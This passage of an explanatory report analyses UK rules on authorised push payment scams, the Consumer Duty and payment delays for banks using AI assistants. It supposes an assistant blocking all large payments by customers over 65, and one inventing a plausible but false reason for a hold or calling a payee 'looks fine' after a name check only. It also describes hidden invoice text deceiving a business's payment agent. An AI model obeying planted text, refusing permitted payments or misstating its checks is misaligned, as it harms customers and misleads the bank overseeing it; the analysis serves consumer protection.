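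Firms spent an estimated extra £44m to £56m a year on preventing fraud and handling claims. Subtracting that from the £73m leaves a net benefit of £17m to £29m. Some fraud may have moved to international payments, which the rules do not cover. Losses to international APP scams rose from £21m in 2023 to £60m in 2025. If the rules caused all of that increase, and scams that take longer to surface fell as much as the others, Frontier's estimate ranges from a net cost of £4m to a net benefit of £8m. Frontier still thinks a net benefit is more likely, because it expects fraud would have grown without the rules.

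### Why the refund figures differ

According to Frontier's figures, victims got back 65 per cent of the money they lost in APP scams after the rules took effect, up from 54 per cent before. Individual firms that had already promised refunds, mostly under an earlier voluntary code, paid back between 48 and 94 per cent, while other firms paid back between 21 and 45 per cent.

A firm at the bottom of that range may still be following the rules. Its customers may lose more money through cryptocurrency exchanges, and some of the variation reflects how firms record data. But firms also decide claims differently. One rejected more than a quarter of claims because the customer had not been cautious enough, while others never used that exception.

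The Payment Systems Regulator's *PSR 2024 APP scam performance data* (2026) gives a much higher figure than Frontier's 65 per cent. In the policy's first year, victims got back £173m, or 88 per cent of the money lost in scams within its scope. Consumers reported about 269,000 claims, of which 188,000 were in scope. The 88 per cent excludes claims that firms judged ineligible, whereas Frontier's figure includes most of them.

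The 88 per cent figure shows how much of their money customers recover once their bank accepts that the rules apply. The 65 per cent figure is a better guide for somebody who has just lost money and does not know how her bank will treat the claim. The PSR's measure also has a weakness as a test of banks' conduct, because a bank that wrongly judges a claim ineligible removes it from the calculation instead of lowering its score.

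UK Finance's totals rose in 2025 while Frontier found a fall, mainly because the two date scams differently. Frontier tested this by sorting its data by claim date and leaving out investment scams, and the two sets of figures then broadly agreed. UK Finance also counts business and international payments that the rules do not cover. In response to the evaluation, UK Finance objected that Frontier's method misses many romance and investment scams. Frontier accepts that it cannot yet judge the effect on scams that take a long time to come to light.

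Refundee, a firm that represents victims, told Frontier that its investment fraud clients took 18 months on average to report. Its clients may not be typical, but if the usual delay is close to that, many investment fraud victims will miss the 13-month deadline. Frontier's data end too early to show how many.

### Whether refunds make customers careless

Some people may take less care with their payments if they expect a refund, a problem economists call moral hazard. The PSR allowed the £100 excess for this reason. According to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026), the PSR has since said there is no evidence of significant moral hazard.

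The PSR's dashboard relies on the number of claims that banks reject for lack of caution, which is a poor measure of how careful customers are. Frontier put these rejections at about 3 per cent of claims by value and 4 per cent by number. Banks told Frontier that the exception for lack of caution is hard to use even when they believe a customer has been careless, so customers could become somewhat less careful without any change in the number of rejections.

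A January 2025 survey is more persuasive because it found that only 24 per cent of consumers knew the policy existed, and only half of APP scam victims sought a refund. People who have never heard of the refund cannot be relying on it. That may change, since banks now have to tell customers about their rights.

False claims also seem rare. Firms rejected 0.5 per cent of claims by value after establishing that the customer was party to the fraud, though a few firms suspect that more such claims get through.

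The risk that reimbursement makes customers less careful probably varies with the type of scam. A customer who believes thieves are emptying her account is trying to save her money, so the prospect of a refund is unlikely to affect her much. Someone tempted by a suspiciously cheap phone might well take a chance if she thinks the bank will cover the loss. The £100 excess is a stronger deterrent in purchase scams, where it is about 15 per cent of the average loss, than for a £12,000 payment, where it is less than 1 per cent.

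### When the fraudster deceives an AI agent

The rules fit poorly when software makes the payment and nobody deceives the customer. In Arzu Abbasova's example for RUSI, hidden text in an invoice misleads a small business's AI agent.

The owner's advance consent may well cover that payment. But the definition of an APP scam in the *FPS Reimbursement Rules* requires someone to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a Consumer" into transferring money, and the fraudster never dealt with the owner. She could argue that deceiving her agent was a way of deceiving her, but the definition leaves open whether that counts.

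The PSR has answered two similar questions about people. A client whose accountant or lawyer makes a payment that turns out to be a scam may be able to claim if she personally authorised it. If a customer gives a fraudster control of her account, the payments he makes do not qualify under the reimbursement rules, though they may count as unauthorised. By analogy, an owner who checked and approved each of the agent's payments would probably have a claim, because the false bank details would have deceived her too. An owner who had given only general permission would be in a weaker position.

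Her other option is to argue that she never authorised the payment, in which case the separate rules on unauthorised payments would require a prompt refund. Abbasova points out that permission to pay existing suppliers using verified bank details is different from permission to choose whom to pay. If the owner gave only the narrower permission, a payment to new details looks unauthorised. If she gave the wider one, the bank can argue that she consented, and she may get nothing under either set of rules.

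The customer would have a stronger claim against the bank if it had supplied the agent. She could argue that the bank had breached her mandate, because its own software had paid someone she never told it to pay. The outcome would probably depend on what she agreed to when she switched the agent on, so a bank has good reason to state plainly which payees its agent may pay and when the agent must ask her first.

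### Changes the PSR is considering

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) intends to consult on amendments in December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026). There was no sign of the consultation paper by 5 December. The plans cover claims that banks cannot resolve within 35 business days, and the treatment of "returns from investment", presumably money that a fraudster pays back to keep a victim investing. The PSR may also require firms to supply annual data on the online platforms and other services that fraudsters use to reach victims.

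The PSR is also considering further guidance on the consumer standard of caution, on disputes with genuine traders, and on transfers between a customer's own accounts. That guidance would be a good place to explain when an assistant's warning counts as an intervention. The 13-month deadline was up for discussion with industry and consumer groups over the summer, but the PSR has not committed to changing it. It expects to publish its decisions in May 2027 and to bring any changes into force within six months. The roadmap does not mention payments by AI agents.

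## What the Consumer Duty demands of a bank that uses an assistant

The Consumer Duty governs how a bank treats a customer before any money is lost, while the reimbursement rules settle who pays afterwards. The Duty applies whether or not she loses anything. The FCA's *Consumer Duty implementation* (2024) explains that the Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and that it came into force on 31 July 2023 for products on open sale.

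The Duty also applies to payments outside the refund rules. If the customer with £12,000 sends it through her own account at a second bank, the first bank owes her no refund, but it still had to meet the Duty when she talked to its assistant.

### Principle 12 and the rules beneath it

The FCA Handbook, the regulator's rulebook, builds the Duty in layers. Principle 12 is the one-sentence requirement to deliver good outcomes. A chapter called PRIN 2A expands it, starting with three "cross-cutting" rules that apply to all of a firm's dealings with retail customers. The firm must:

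- act in good faith, which means dealing honestly, fairly and openly, in line with what customers can reasonably expect;
- avoid causing them foreseeable harm;
- enable and support them to pursue their financial objectives.

PRIN 2A sets detailed rules for four outcomes: products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and consumer support. The price outcome matters little here, but the products outcome matters more because an assistant is part of the service that comes with the account. The bank has to design that service for the people who will use it, including some who will have a fraudster on the phone.

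A bank must do what a prudent firm in the same business would reasonably do, given its customers' needs. It does not have to guarantee that nobody gets defrauded. The standard can rise over time. If most banks' assistants start asking a question or two before raising a limit, a bank whose assistant asks nothing will find it harder to show that it acted prudently.

### Scams as foreseeable harm

FG22/5, the FCA's main guidance on the Duty, includes among its examples of foreseeable harm customers falling victim to scams because a firm's systems for detecting or preventing them are inadequate, or because the firm did not properly design, test, tailor and monitor its scam warnings. Under this guidance, a bank with poor defences can be a cause of the customer's loss, along with the fraudster.

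Whether harm was foreseeable depends on what the bank knew, or should have known, at the time. In the £12,000 case, the bank knows that safe account scams exist, that fraudsters give their victims cover stories, and that a victim may need a higher limit before she can pay. It does not have to know that this customer is lying about the building work. The case would be different if she had raised her limit months earlier to buy a car and the later payment looked like many others she had made.

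Under the Duty, customers remain responsible for their own decisions as long as the bank has enabled them to make those decisions properly. Customers who lose money on an investment they understood to be risky have no complaint about foreseeable harm, but a customer who thinks she is rescuing her savings has not accepted any such risk.

The Duty fills part of the gap that *Philipp* left. A bank that had strong evidence of fraud and a contractual right to refuse the payment would need a good reason for sending the money, although the Duty does not turn every such right into an obligation. The FCA has separate guidance on when banks may delay payments.

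### Warnings, questions and friction

According to the FCA's *Consumer understanding* (2026), the understanding outcome means that customers should get the information they need, at the right time, to make effective and properly informed decisions. For the customer with £12,000, the right time is probably when she asks for the higher limit, because by the time she reaches the payment screen she has already told her story once and has a reason to stick to it.

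An assistant that told her the payee "looks fine" after checking only the name would fail this test. Unlike a customer suing for negligent misstatement, the FCA would not need to prove that she relied on the answer or lost money because of it.

The support outcome contains the rule most relevant to her request. A bank must build "appropriate friction" into its services, meaning steps that slow a customer down enough to consider her options and the risks. The same rules forbid unreasonable barriers. Both requirements apply to requests to raise a limit, and a bank can satisfy both only by varying the friction with the risk. A customer who wants an extra £200 for a payee she has paid for years should get it at once. Two or three questions about a first payment of £12,000 would take an honest customer perhaps a minute.

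A bank could reply that raising a limit moves no money, and that it adds friction later, at the payment screen. That is a fair defence if the later check is good, but not if she sees only a standard warning about dishonest builders.

### A customer who can reach only an assistant

The support rules do not require a particular channel, so a bank can offer most of its help through an app if that help meets customers' needs. Unlike many requests, a suspected scam usually needs a person, because someone has to test the customer's story, possibly while a fraudster is coaching her.

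Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service* identifies the risk in automation as the loss of the nuance that human support can offer, particularly for vulnerable customers. A bank's assistant can arrange for a trained colleague to ring the customer the next morning. If it leaves the limit unchanged until then, the delay may annoy her, but her money will still be in her account. If it raises the limit before the call, the help will probably come too late.

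A bank that judges its assistant by the share of chats that end without a member of staff stepping in gives its designers a reason to make the handover hard to find. It would also count the scam victim who gets her limit in 40 seconds as a success.

### Vulnerable customers

The FCA treats a customer as vulnerable if her personal circumstances make her especially susceptible to harm. Its 2021 guidance, FG21/1, groups the causes under health, life events, financial or emotional resilience, and capability, such as confidence with technology. The FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025) explains that the Duty then raised the standard by requiring good outcomes for all customers, including vulnerable ones.

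This test is wider than the one for reimbursement, which concerns only the particular scam. A recently widowed customer who would have believed the caller anyway might not count as vulnerable when the bank decides her refund, but the bank still had to take her bereavement into account when she mentioned it in the chat.

The customer in the example may not mention anything that makes her vulnerable. Many people keep quiet because they are embarrassed or fear being treated differently, according to Credit Connect's *Regulator finds gaps in support for vulnerable customers* (2025), an account of the FCA's review. In that review, 44 per cent of vulnerable customers reported negative experiences, compared with 33 per cent of others. Of those who had told their firm about their circumstances, 74 per cent thought staff had asked the right questions, but only 58 per cent said the firm had acted to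 give them the support they needed.

Those figures mostly describe dealings with people, so they do not show that an assistant would do worse. Some customers may find it easier to type that they are struggling than to say it aloud. The drop from 74 to 58 per cent suggests that firms are better at hearing about a problem than at acting on it. An assistant could easily fail in the same way by replying with sympathy and then carrying out the original request.

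Simmons & Simmons' *FCA review* reports that the FCA also found unclear escalation processes at many firms. A bank with that problem would have to fix it before it could give its assistant a sensible handover rule, because the assistant needs somewhere to send the customer. A bank could also use AI to check its chats for signs of vulnerability. Linklaters notes that the FCA praised a firm for using an AI tool to search call recordings for such signs.

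### Failures that would probably breach the Duty

The table applies the rules to the £12,000 request. Its judgements are inferences from the wording of the rules, since the FCA has not ruled on this case.

| What happens | Rule most at risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant raises the limit without a question, though the bank's fraud systems rate the payment as high risk | Foreseeable harm; support | The bank had the warning signs and added no friction |
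| The customer writes that a caller is telling her what to type, and the assistant carries on | Foreseeable harm | Few honest payments involve a coach |
| The assistant says the payee "looks fine" after a name check | Understanding | The answer implies a fraud check that nobody made |
| The customer asks for a person and the assistant offers the same menu again | Support | She faces an unreasonable barrier when she most needs help |
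| The bank words its warnings mainly so that it can refuse refunds later | Good faith | The warning serves the bank's interests at her expense |
| The assistant refuses all large payments by customers over 65 | Financial objectives; support | Honest customers cannot use their own money |

A single lapse does not necessarily breach the Duty, because a bank with reasonable systems may still have an assistant that misses one well-disguised scam among thousands of chats. The behaviour in the first row would be much more serious if it resulted from how the bank had set up the assistant than if it were a rare malfunction that staff found and corrected.

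The last row matters because a bank cannot meet the Duty simply by blocking everything. The 68-year-old with the leaking roof also has a financial objective, which is to pay her roofer.

### The manager who answers for the assistant

Responsibility inside the bank falls on named people under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. The regime has no role specifically for AI, so responsibility for the assistant may fall to the executive who runs technology and operations, fall to the head of retail banking, or be shared between them. The bank's documents should make clear who is responsible.

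The FCA can act against a senior manager if it proves that the bank broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where the breach occurred, and that the manager did not take the steps that someone in the post could reasonably have taken to prevent it. A manager is therefore not automatically liable for a bad answer from the assistant. Relevant evidence would include whether the manager knew the assistant could raise limits and whether anyone had tested what it did when a customer sounded coached.

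A bank remains responsible for an assistant it buys from a technology company. A case from before the current assistants gives some idea of the consequences. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank properly managed its supplier for a new IT system, and moving customers to that system in 2018 was disastrous.

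Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said that the regulator would rely on the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty to hold bosses responsible for AI, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

### What the FCA published about AI in 2026

Three publications apply this framework to AI. The first is *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), which the FCA's Board commissioned from Sheldon Mills, an executive director, and published on 6 July. It predicts that customers will increasingly delegate financial decisions to AI, which could make services easier to use but could also increase fraud and consumer harm. One of its seven recommendations is that the FCA monitor the move to autonomous systems and adapt its rules accordingly.

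A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* concludes that the Duty and the senior managers regime will stay as they are, with some clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI. CMS's *The Mills Review* describes a framework that is broadly sound but may come under strain as AI gains autonomy. For bank assistants, most of that strain is still to come. The people who designed and approved the service are fairly easy to identify when Cora or AIR answers a question or freezes a card, but harder to identify when an agent chooses whom to pay.

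The Review also touches on customers who cannot get past the software. In Retail Banker International's *Mills Review industry comments*, James Towner of the customer service company ArvatoConnect reads it as a warning about a two-tier system, in which digitally confident customers do well while vulnerable ones get stuck in automated "doom-loops". Towner's company has a commercial interest here, but a frightened customer who keeps getting the same menu is a good example of the second group.

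On 19 October the FCA followed with *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from the FCA's supervision and its work with firms testing AI. According to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. A briefing in *Law & AI* from the law firm Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and to be ready to show the FCA evidence.

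EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the examples add no new requirements. They address testing results across different groups of customers. For an assistant, that could mean checking whether it responds worse to older customers or those with poor English when they describe a scam. In a speech the same day, Rusu said major incident reports should cover significant AI failures and near misses. If a bank discovered that its assistant had been raising limits for scam victims for a week, it would be hard for the bank to call that insignificant.

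The third publication, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), came out on 24 November and covers AI that takes actions as well as answering questions. The fullest account is Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). The firm and its senior managers remain responsible, whether the firm built the system or bought it. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and which controls it needs in real time.

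For payments, the control has to work in "real time", during the conversation, for example by stopping the assistant from raising a limit while the bank's fraud score is above a set level. A bank might learn from a monthly review of chat records that its assistant had mishandled a scam, but the £12,000 would have gone weeks earlier.

Albu also reports that firms should prepare for customers who use their own AI agents. Firms need to know when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. They should also consider whether to accept payment orders from agents at all. In Arzu Abbasova's example of the altered invoice, a bank that had settled these points in advance would at least know whether the owner's permission extended to new bank details.

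The Duty protects the customer when she asks her bank's assistant about a caller, but not when she asks a general-purpose chatbot, which the FCA regards as outside its remit. Customers may not know the difference. In an FCA survey of 5,026 people in April, only 40 per cent correctly said that they would have no formal route to redress after using a general-purpose AI tool for investment advice.

### Whether principles are enough

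None of these publications creates a rule specifically for AI, and the FCA does not plan any. It argues that existing frameworks already reduce many of the risks, and that firms need flexibility to adapt as technology changes. Ashley Alder, who chairs the FCA, said relying on the Duty and the senior managers regime is "critical" to keeping pace with AI. Firms seldom ask for more rules, and they strongly support this approach, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*.

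In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise financial regulators, found that the main public financial institutions were "not doing enough to manage the risks" from AI, Computer Weekly reported. It was also not confident that the financial system was ready for a major AI incident, according to Insurance Business' *FCA launches forward-looking review as 'agentic AI' reshapes financial services*. The Committee asked for practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers must do to meet their responsibilities.

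The October examples are largely a response to that request. The Latham & Watkins briefing suggests that firms needed the examples too because, although they welcomed the FCA's approach, they struggled to apply general rules to new situations.

The principles work quite well in the £12,000 case. The rules on foreseeable harm and friction cover the main failures without mentioning chatbots, and they would still apply if banks replaced their assistants with something else. A detailed rule from 2023 would probably have covered scripted menus but not software that can change a payment limit.

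The principles give much less guidance on quantities. They do not specify how suspicious a payment must be before the assistant has to hand over to a person, how quickly that person must respond, or how many honest customers the bank may delay for each scam it stops. Two banks could reach very different answers in good faith, and neither would know whether it had complied until the FCA examined it. A short statement of minimum expectations for assistants that can change limits or move money would remove some of that uncertainty without requiring an AI rulebook.

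Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect the FCA to act on failings in the use of AI that it has detected at more than 200 firms. If it does, its enforcement decisions will give banks some of the detail that the principles leave out.

### What a customer can do about a breach

The customer cannot sue the bank for breaching the Consumer Duty. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets private individuals claim damages when a firm breaks certain FCA rules, but the FCA excluded the Duty from that right. When the FCA consulted on the Duty in 2021, consumer organisations generally supported a right to sue, and firms opposed it.

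A breach of the Duty would not give the customer a claim that *Philipp* has ruled out. But if she had some other claim, such as one for a careless assurance about the payee, a court might treat the Duty as evidence of what a careful bank would do.

The FCA can fine the bank and require it to compensate customers, but it does not take up individual cases. A customer who believes the assistant failed her has to complain first to the bank and then, if still dissatisfied, to the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman must take the FCA's rules and guidance into account when it decides what is fair.

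## When a bank may delay or refuse a payment, and what it may tell the customer

The friction that the Consumer Duty calls for must fit within a legal deadline. Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017), a bank that receives a payment order must get the money to the receiving bank by the end of the next business day. Because Faster Payments usually take seconds, most customers don't realise the bank has this long. Under the Regulations, a bank needs no special power to hold a payment overnight while it makes checks.

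### Refusing an order

Regulation 82 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* forbids a bank from refusing an order when the customer has met all the conditions in her contract, unless making the payment would be unlawful. A bank that wants to refuse suspicious payments therefore needs a contract term that allows it, as it does under the common-law mandate. If the contract sets a payment limit, the bank can refuse an order above that limit even if it suspects nothing.

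These rules apply only once the customer orders a payment. If the customer with £12,000 has only asked the assistant for a higher limit, the bank has no payment to delay or refuse yet. Its terms and the Consumer Duty govern the bank's answer to that request.

### The power to delay since October 2024

One business day was too little time to investigate complex scams and "break the spell" of the fraudster, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). Since 30 October 2024, *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) have let a sending bank hold a payment for longer if:

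- it has established reasonable grounds to suspect that the order follows fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer;
- it established those grounds by the end of the business day after it received the order;
- it is using the time to contact the customer or another relevant party, such as the police or the receiving bank, so that it can decide whether to pay.

The bank may hold the payment only for as long as it needs to make those enquiries, and must end the hold by the close of the fourth business day after it received the order. The power covers sterling payments within the UK that the customer initiates. It does not cover card payments or international transfers, so it would not have allowed Barclays to delay Mrs Philipp's payments to the United Arab Emirates.

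The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (FG24/6, 2024) explains that reasonable grounds to suspect fraud need an "objective factual foundation", which is more than speculation but less than knowledge. An unusual payment gives the bank a reason to ask questions, and the answers may give it grounds for suspicion. The payment is not necessarily suspicious in itself, since even people with steady habits sometimes make unusual ones.

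The FCA's draft included a list of risk factors. Firms objected that the list would soon be out of date and encourage them to delay any payment that matched an item on it, so the FCA removed it. Banks are therefore free to respond to new scams, but a bank designing an assistant has no official list of worrying answers to look for.

The FCA said when it consulted on the guidance that the legislation does not oblige banks to delay payments. But a bank that had strong grounds for suspicion and sent the money anyway would have to justify that under the Consumer Duty. A bank also cannot use the power to delay payments to hold a whole category of them, such as every first payment to a builder.

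### £12,000 ordered on a Friday afternoon

Suppose the customer gets her higher limit and orders the payment to J. Carter at 3pm on a Friday. She has told the assistant that the money is for building work. The bank's fraud system stops the payment, and the assistant asks who gave her the account details. She replies that a man from the bank's security team did. The table assumes the bank's business days are Monday to Friday.

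| When | What the bank can or must do |
|---|---|
| Friday, 3pm | It receives the order, holds the payment and starts asking questions. |
| Saturday and Sunday | These days do not count towards the deadlines, but the bank should still try to reach her. |
| Monday, end of day | It must have sent the money, refused the order, or established reasonable grounds and told her about the delay. |
| Tuesday to Thursday | It can continue its enquiries, but must pay as soon as they show that it should. |
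| Thursday, end of day | It must have sent the money, or refused the order and told her so. |

Banks may set a cut-off time late in the day. If this bank's cut-off was 5pm and she ordered the payment at 6pm, the order would count as received on Monday. Each deadline would then fall one business day later, and the final one would be Friday.

The Regulations count the extra time in business days, so it can be longer than the "up to a further 72 hours" described in the Treasury's memorandum. An order placed on a Friday gets 72 hours, but for an order placed on a Wednesday, the extra time runs from the end of Thursday to the end of the following Tuesday, which is five days.

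The FCA expects the money to stay in her account during the hold and earn any interest due, although she cannot spend it. The bank may also try to dissuade her from paying some other way. Firms had asked the FCA to confirm this because a victim who trusts the fraudster may go to another bank.

The power to delay a payment does not include a right to refuse it. If the bank still has only a suspicion on Thursday evening, it needs a contract term to refuse the payment, as Barclays had when it blocked Mrs Philipp's third transfer.

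### Whether a chat can supply the grounds

If a customer's own words are specific enough, they can give the bank reasonable grounds. FG24/6 tells banks to consider the circumstances of the individual payment, their own intelligence and the results of their fraud detection technology. Her chat messages are evidence of those circumstances.

"It's for building work" gives the bank almost no reason to suspect fraud beyond the large first payment itself, because thousands of honest customers could write the same. Her later message does give it reason, because it contradicts the building work and the bank knows that its security team does not give out account details for customers to pay. A customer who wrote "he says I mustn't tell you" would probably also give the bank enough reason. The assistant's questions are therefore useful even if they do not change her mind, because her answers can show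 that an unusual payment is also suspicious.

It is less clear who must be suspicious when no employee has read the chat. The Regulations require the "payment service provider", meaning the firm, to have established reasonable grounds for suspicion. They do not mention employees or require any particular person to have felt suspicious. The FCA also expects banks to take account of assessments made by technology, so there is a good argument that software can establish the grounds on the bank's behalf.

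However, FG24/6 accepts that deciding whether an unusual payment is suspicious may require judgement, possibly a person's. In most cases, a bank can avoid this argument by having someone read the chat and record why the payment looks like a scam by the end of Monday. A hold confirmed this way is much easier to defend.

If the customer's message is logged but neither the bank's staff nor its fraud systems have used it by the end of Monday, the bank has not established anything from it and cannot rely on it to extend the delay. The FCA or the Ombudsman could still conclude that the bank should have known what she wrote.

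### Tipping off

Section 333A of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes tipping off an offence. People in regulated businesses, including banks, commit it if they reveal that someone has reported suspected money laundering to the authorities or to the firm's own reporting officer, and the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation. Revealing that a money laundering investigation is under way or planned can also be an offence. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

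None of this prevents a bank from telling a customer that it thinks someone is scamming her, but telling her what it has done about the receiving account is risky. Suppose the bank has reported J. Carter's account as a suspected mule account, and the assistant tells her so while the fraudster is on the phone. If she repeats it to him, he could empty the account before anyone can freeze it.

According to the FCA, a bank's decision to delay a payment is separate from its decision whether to report money laundering. Telling a customer that a payment is on hold therefore does not reveal that a report exists.

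The bank or its staff might commit a crime if they let the assistant disclose a report, though the assistant itself cannot. The simplest safeguard is to keep reports out of the data the assistant can use. The assistant should also give the same answer to everyone who asks whether the bank has reported a payee. If it evaded the question only when there was a report, people could infer that one existed.

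If the bank begins to suspect that the customer is part of the fraud, however, the FCA expects it not to share its concerns with her, so a member of staff should take over from the assistant.

### Decisions made by software

Until February 2026, UK data protection law generally barred firms from leaving significant decisions about people entirely to software. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* relaxed that rule. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

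Under the 2025 Act, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and significant if it has a legal or similarly serious effect on the person. Refusing to send £12,000 is probably significant and holding it for an hour probably isn't, but a hold of four business days might be if the customer lost a house because of it. Since the bank can't always tell in advance which holds will be significant, it would be safer to apply the safeguards to all of them.

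The safeguards require the bank to tell her about the decision and let her respond to it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. An employee's approval of every hold without reading the chat would be unlikely to count as meaningful human involvement. Similarly, FG24/6 says that a bank delaying payments will probably need staff whom customers can reach in real time.

Banks also need a lawful basis for using a customer's data. Wiggin's *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* describes a new one, "recognised legitimate interests", which covers preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people. It seems well suited to stopping scams, except that the Act does not let firms rely on it for significant decisions that software makes alone. Stricter conditions apply to health data. If the customer mentions a recent stroke, a person should decide what that means for her payment.

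### The reasons the bank must give

A bank that delays a payment under the 2024 power must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything it needs from her. A bank that refuses a payment must tell the customer, give its reasons if possible, and explain how to correct any factual mistake behind the decision. In both cases it can leave out anything it would be unlawful to tell her.

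The FCA expects the notice of a delay to include the grounds for suspicion, in enough detail for the customer to understand the risk. "Your payment is under review" would not be enough. The bank must also send the notice by a method it has agreed with her, so a reply in the chat may not count if the bank's terms specify a text or a letter.

The bank must give the customer its real reasons. An assistant built on a language model could produce a plausible reason unrelated to the hold, so the bank should supply the reason from its own records. A fraudster may also learn from specific reasons what to have the customer say next time. The Regulations contain no general exception for that risk, but the bank can describe what the customer said without explaining how its fraud models work.

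For the Friday payment, this message should satisfy the rules on reasons, tipping off and automated decisions:

> We have paused your £12,000 payment to J. Carter because we think this may be a scam. You told us the money was for building work, then said our security team gave you the account details. We never ask customers to move money to keep it safe. Our system paused this payment automatically. You can call the number on the back of your card to speak to a person who can review the decision. Could you tell us how you found J. Carter, and whether we have got anything wrong? You can also ask us to cancel the payment. We will decide as soon as we can, and by the end of Thursday at the latest.

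If the bank has spoken to her and decides to refuse, it could write:

> We will not send your £12,000 payment to J. Carter because we still think it is a scam. You told us that a caller asked you to move the money, and you could not give us a quote or an address for any building work. A member of our fraud team made this decision. If any of these facts are wrong, you can call us or send us the builder's quote, and we will look at it again.

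Neither message mentions a report or an investigation. If she asks about one, the assistant could reply, "We can't discuss whether we have reported any person or account."

### Who pays for a mistaken delay

Suppose instead that the payment is legitimate. A buyer has to send her solicitor the last £12,000 for a house purchase that completes on Monday, and the bank holds the money until Thursday. The bank may have good reason to be suspicious, since fraudsters often pose as solicitors with new bank details. If the buyer has to pay interest for completing late, at 8 per cent a year on £300,000, she owes the seller about £197 for the three days.

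The bank must cover that sum, even if it had good grounds for the delay. Under the 2024 amendments, it is liable for any charges and interest the customer has to pay because of the delay, whether or not it eventually sends the money. The FCA interprets this to include a third party's charges for late payment but not wider losses, such as a missed investment. The buyer would probably have to pay for a second removal van and a hotel herself, and the bank would owe her nothing under this rule if the seller pulled out.

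A bank that held the payment past Monday without reasonable grounds would break the ordinary deadline. Even then, the specific compensation rule in *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* covers only charges and interest. She might recover more by suing for breach of contract, depending on the bank's terms. The assistant could help by asking whether a payment has a deadline, so that staff could deal with hers first.

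The bank has a financial incentive to delay payments. Holding the payment costs it £197 in this example, while an ordinary £12,000 scam would cost it £5,950 in reimbursement. A hold therefore saves the bank money if the chance of a scam is above about 3 per cent, assuming the hold would stop the scam and ignoring staff time. The honest customer bears most of the harm from a false alarm, so the requirement for reasonable grounds protects her better than the compensation does.

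Frontier Economics compared the fraud controls of 23 firms and found that eight had introduced or changed payment delays since 2023. Six of those eight had not previously promised to refund scam victims. One firm said that delaying business payments could disrupt payrolls, supply chains and property transactions. The firms gave Frontier no comparable figures on how many legitimate payments they had delayed. The Ombudsman reported relatively few complaints about delays, but a customer whose money arrives a day late may not bother to complain. Banks should have better figures, because FG24/6 asks them to record the grounds for each delay, how long it lasted and whether they eventually sent the money.

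## How branch and telephone staff intervene

Delaying a payment helps only if the bank uses the time to change the customer's mind, which bank staff were trying to do long before AI assistants existed. The main procedure in branches is the Banking Protocol, a UK scheme that lets staff call the police out to a customer they suspect is being scammed. Some banks also have telephone teams for customers who refuse to believe they have been deceived.

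### The Banking Protocol, step by step

The scheme began as a London pilot in October 2016, and all 45 police forces had adopted it by March 2018, according to UK Finance. Action Fraud, then the national fraud reporting service, explained that the scheme was a response to fraudsters who tricked customers into withdrawing cash at a branch and handing it over. A police visit suits that crime well because somebody has to come and collect the money.

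The procedure starts when an employee becomes suspicious. Surrey Police mention signs that a customer is under pressure or that a criminal is coaching her. According to Which?, staff should also ask questions, such as what the money is for, when a transaction is out of character. The sum need not be large. In Inverness, an elderly woman worried staff when she asked for £2,000 to pay for work on her driveway.

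The next step is to talk to the customer in private. In Stowmarket, Suffolk, an elderly customer urgently wanted to withdraw £19,000. UK Finance (2019) reports that "sensitive questioning in a private room" revealed that a caller posing as the tax authority had threatened the customer with jail. A private room gets the customer away from the queue and from anyone who has come along to watch them.

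If the employee still suspects fraud, they dial 999 and try to keep the customer in the branch. Police call handlers are also trained in the scheme, so the employee should not have to explain it from scratch. Officers then come to the branch, investigate and arrest any suspects who are still there. Trading Standards, the local consumer protection service, may help if the suspect is a rogue trader.

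UK Finance describes a case from April 2025 in which two customers had paid a roofing company £16,000 for guttering work and returned to their branch because the company wanted another £15,000. The company had cold-called them, and they had no contract. The roofers had followed them in a van and were waiting outside. A member of staff called the police, who stopped the van and arrested both people in it. The customers seem to have told the bank the truth about what the money was for, so a true answer about building work does not make a payment safe.

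Police may follow up away from the branch. In the Inverness case, officers went to the woman's home, found a group of suspected rogue traders and arrested one, according to UK Finance's *Banking Protocol scheme is going from strength to strength*. Police forces can also warn banks that a customer is vulnerable to fraud through a separate scheme, Vulnerable Victims Notification. The scheme is used by 32 of the 45 forces, and banks and other payment firms received 741 notices through it in 2025. Even if every notice had followed a Banking Protocol call, there would have been only about one notice for every 16 calls.

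### The extension to telephone and online banking

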